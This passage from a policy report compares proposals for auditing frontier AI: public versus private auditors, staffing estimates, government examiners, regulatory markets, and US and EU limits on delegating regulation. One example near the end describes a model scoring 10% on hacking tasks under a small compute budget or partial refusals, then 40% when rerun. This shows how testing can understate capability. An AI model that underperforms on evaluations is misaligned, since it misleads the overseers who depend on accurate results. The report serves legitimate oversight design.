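Stein and colleagues derive a rule from these cases for choosing who should audit. Policymakers first ask how critical an audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it. A company may choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised. Policymakers then ask who has, or could acquire, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private auditors become more attractive when there are many audits and little secret information is involved. Finally, policymakers choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

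Under this rule, public bodies should take part directly in tests of frontier AI that concern severe risks such as threats to national security, require access to a model's internals, or produce dangerous information. Private auditors under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits, and benchmarks that need only the access a customer has.

This result depends on how dangerous policymakers think AI is. Stein and colleagues gave AI an average score of 1.7 to 2.9, a range that starts just above the score for credit ratings and ends above the score for nuclear plants. A policymaker who expects only minor harms could follow the same rule and leave nearly everything to private auditors.

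The case for private governance audits also deserves some doubt. Stein and colleagues favour them because other industries have well-established methods for such work. But TÜV Rheinland used such methods to audit the breast implant maker PIP and missed its fraud for years. A regulator that leaves governance audits to private firms should at least repeat some of them.

### Hundreds of public staff

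Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US would need hundreds of people for AI audits if the risks stay high and a few companies dominate the market. They counted the staff who do comparable work at other US regulators and scaled the numbers to an AI industry with $25 billion in revenue. For aviation, they counted about 1,800 staff for an industry worth $63 billion, or 29 per billion dollars, which scales to roughly 720 people for AI. The same method gives about 160 based on medical devices, and fewer than 30 based on accounting and radio devices, where private firms do most of the work.

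The researchers call these first, rough approximations. Where an agency did not say how many people did audit work, they often divided its staff equally among its listed duties. Revenue is also a poor guide to the workload. If the industry's revenue rose to $100 billion, the aviation ratio would give a staff of about 2,900, even if developers released no more models.

Existing bodies are smaller than most of these estimates. The UK's AISI said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. The European Commission said that year that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but this included lawyers, economists and administrators, and the office also has duties unrelated to frontier models. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described CAISI as "tiny". CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as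 CAISI Director* (2026) reported that its director had resigned in July after three months.

ABC News also reported that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence. If the government keeps a task, no auditor has to please a paying client, but officials may feel pressure to please politicians instead.

### Reviewer-days for 20 releases

A regulator can estimate its own needs from the number of releases and the share of tests it wants to repeat. Suppose developers submit 20 major releases a year. The regulator judges the evidence for all of them and picks four (20%) at random for back-checks.

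Stein and colleagues asked 11 experts from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how many people such work would take per model within one to three years, if the risks proved serious. The experts estimated that attempts by specialists to draw out dangerous abilities, and tests that give the model extra tools to reveal what it can do or tends to do, would each take 10 to 100 people for a month. They estimated that judging the evidence would take 3 to 20 people for a month. The table assumes 20 working days a month and 200 days of casework per reviewer per year.

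| Work | Low estimate (days) | High estimate (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the evidence for 20 releases | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Repeating both kinds of test for 4 releases | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| Total | 2,800 | 24,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 14 | 120 |
| Reviewers needed to test all 20 releases | 46 | 440 |

Back-checking a fifth of the releases therefore takes less than a third of the staff needed to test all of them. It still has some deterrent effect, because if a developer has five of the 20 releases, there is a 72% chance that the regulator will repeat the tests on at least one of them.

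The range is wide because the experts were unsure how much work new kinds of test would need. They gave their estimates in 2024, and AI tools may since have reduced the labour. A yearly average also understates the staff needed in the busiest months. If three releases arrive together and the regulator wants to test them all within 30 days, it needs at least 60 testers that month on the low estimate. Stein and colleagues suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts under standing agreements, so the regulator can appoint them quickly.

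### Government examiners first

Proposals for overseeing frontier AI differ on how much of this work the government should ever delegate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that found California's law too weak, wants the government to do all of it at first. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that train models with at least 10²⁶ operations and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Some government teams would test the models, and others would continuously examine each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest US banks.

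ARI distinguishes two questions that an examiner may have to answer, whether the developer follows its own safety framework (compliance) and whether that framework meets the federal minimum (adequacy). Suppose a framework says the company will delay a release if the model completes half of a set of cyberattack tasks. An auditor can check that the company ran the test and the model scored below half. Whether half is a safe limit is a question of adequacy, and ARI would never let a private body decide it.

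Private verifiers could later help check compliance, one type of risk at a time, once an official certified that enough competent verifiers existed. In the next phase, the government and a verifier chosen by the developer would both examine the developer. In the final phase, two verifiers would examine it, one chosen by the developer and the other by the government. The regulator could see if the developer's verifier regularly found fewer problems than the other examiner. The government would still do a share of the examinations for each type of risk, so that its staff could reproduce the verifiers' work.

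Developers would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. That cap would have to be loose because there are only a few developers to audit. For example, a verifier that split its work equally among five developers and had no other clients would get 20% of its revenue from each.

Compliance also involves more judgement than this division suggests. If the model scored just under half because the company gave it a small computing budget, the auditor must decide whether the company ran the test it promised. The plan's biggest weakness is that it needs a capable government agency from the first day. ARI acknowledges the need for dedicated funding and special hiring powers, and suggests national laboratory pay rules as one solution.

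### Private auditors with a public overseer

Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the work under an overseer modelled on the PCAOB. They want to avoid relying entirely on the government's expertise, staffing and speed. Auditors could form consortia when no single firm had all the necessary skills. Insurers and public agencies buying AI systems could require audits, which would create demand without waiting for a new safety law.

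This could bring in more specialists sooner than a government hiring programme, but the problem of payment is less settled. Brundage and colleagues want financial ties to be disclosed and a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, but they only call for urgent work on alternatives for who should pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

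Auditors' access to secret material is another practical difficulty. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) cites an argument by Carly Tryens, published by the auditing institute AVERI, that laws require audits to be secure and private but include little detail on how to achieve this. A regulator could set common rules for how auditors may view secret material, instead of leaving each auditor to negotiate with the developer.

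### Competing private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, go further in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* similarly describes IVOs as an outcomes-based and market-based approach. Hadfield gave the keynote at the workshop it reports on.

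The strongest argument for this plan is speed. A private regulator could change a test within weeks, while an agency might need a year to amend a rule. Competition could also show which methods work, at least for harms that happen often enough to measure, such as fraud or leaks of personal data.

It works much less well for rare disasters. Suppose a strict private regulator keeps the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, and a lenient one lets it rise to 1%. The lenient regulator would still have a 95% chance of going five years without a catastrophe. In that case, its record would look as good as the strict one's, and it would probably have more clients. So the government would have to inspect the regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

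### The case for waiting

Some critics think it is too early to make audits compulsory. NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, points out in *Independent Evaluations* that independent audits need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Its *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024) found that the supply of capable evaluators lagged behind AI innovation. ARI also thinks no healthy market of verifiers exists yet. A law passed too soon could force developers to buy weak audits and give the public false confidence.

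In New York City, for example, a 2021 law requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology, the law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. The law gave employers wide discretion over whether it covered their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken it.

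But delay is also risky. In *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues describe the dilemma that acting early can entrench ineffective policies, while acting late can leave society exposed. Stein and colleagues add that regulators in aviation and healthcare learned to write better guidelines through years of access to companies' information. A government that waited for good standards before demanding access would lose that chance. Governments could instead require records and access now, and postpone formal verdicts until the tests were better.

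### Three ways to fail

The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Each proposal guards against some of these failures less well than against others.

ARI covers severe risks well. Its five categories are biological, chemical and other weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator could add categories but not remove them, and the rules would cover models a company uses only internally. ARI covers everyday harms less thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues cover more of them by including addiction to AI and encouragement of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine. Under Hadfield and Clark's plan, coverage would depend on which outcomes the government chose to measure.

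Whether a system protects companies depends partly on how a good report benefits them. Under ARI's plan, passing an examination would never protect a developer from a lawsuit. Verifiers could have limited protection from liability while the government examined the same risks, but would lose it once the public depended on their work. By contrast, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would encourage developers to get certified, but also to look for the least demanding certifier.

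Of these designs, ARI's divides the tasks best, because private firms do checks that someone else can repeat and the government decides what risk is acceptable. If the government can't hire enough examiners, private auditors of the kind Brundage and colleagues propose could do more of the compliance work, but they would need the fund and the government-assigned second auditor from the start.

### The private nondelegation doctrine

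US law also bars Congress from giving a private body the power to regulate others without sufficient government control, a rule known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers only proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

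The Court applied similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit estimates how much money a federal fund for telephone and internet service will need, and telecommunications companies pay into the fund. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the non-profit only makes recommendations and the Federal Communications Commission makes the final decision.

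The law on enforcement is less settled. Appeals courts disagreed about whether a private horse-racing authority could investigate and punish people when the government reviewed its decisions only afterwards. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told those courts to reconsider in light of the telephone case. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA, the stockbrokers' industry body, probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

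These cases suggest that an AI auditor may collect evidence and recommend a finding, as long as the regulator can review the finding before it takes effect. Hadfield and Clark's private regulators would face greater legal risk because they would both write and enforce rules. The government could reduce that risk by approving each rule, but the plan would then lose much of the speed that makes it attractive.

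Lawmakers can't make an overseer modelled on the PCAOB independent of politics just by calling it private. Congress set up the PCAOB as a private non-profit, but in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court treated it as part of the government for constitutional purposes and struck down a rule that made its board members hard to remove.

### The Meroni doctrine

The EU's version of this limit comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private-law bodies run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. The Court of Justice held that an EU institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers whose use it can check against objective criteria, not wide discretion to make policy.

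The court has since allowed more delegation than a strict reading would suggest. In 2014 it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator to ban short selling in an emergency, because the law set conditions and required consultation. That regulator is a public agency, however, so the judgment may not extend to private companies.

The AI Office is part of the Commission and makes its decisions within it. Outside experts it appoints to evaluate a model can run tests and report what they find, but a contract that also let them decide how much risk Europeans should accept would be hard to reconcile with *Meroni*. The office must also choose suitable experts. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on the qualifications and independence such experts should have.

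### Enough expertise to say no

A regulator can keep the final decision in law and still let someone else make it in practice. The FDA refused nine medical devices that outside reviewers had recommended for clearance, and it could do so because its own staff were able to judge them. An agency without such staff could have cleared all nine and still satisfied both the American and the European doctrine.

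Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed only 10% of a set of hacking tasks. A specialist at the regulator would ask how much computing power the model had, whether it refused some of the tasks, and whether the tested version matches the one the developer plans to release. If the answers were unsatisfactory, the specialist could run the test again with ten times the computing power. If the model then completed 40% of the tasks, the regulator would have grounds to reject the report and could defend that decision in court, whereas an official who knew only that the evaluator was accredited would have no such grounds.

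The same applies to tests that outsiders design. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a benchmark meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. The company Scale AI published it under a partnership with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale has expertise that an agency may lack, but it also supplies data to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. Before relying on such a benchmark, a regulator needs chemists who can tell whether its questions resemble the steps where people trying to make a weapon get stuck.

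The regulator needs specialists for each severe risk it regulates, but not an expert for every question a company might raise. Stein and colleagues estimate that technical specialists make up 70% to 90% of the relevant staff in both aviation and medical device regulation.

Those specialists also need practice. If they only read other people's reports, their knowledge of how developers build and test models will gradually become outdated, and they may get bored and leave. Stein and colleagues advise public bodies to build expertise by doing audits themselves. A regulator should therefore keep running some difficult tests even after private firms can run them more cheaply.
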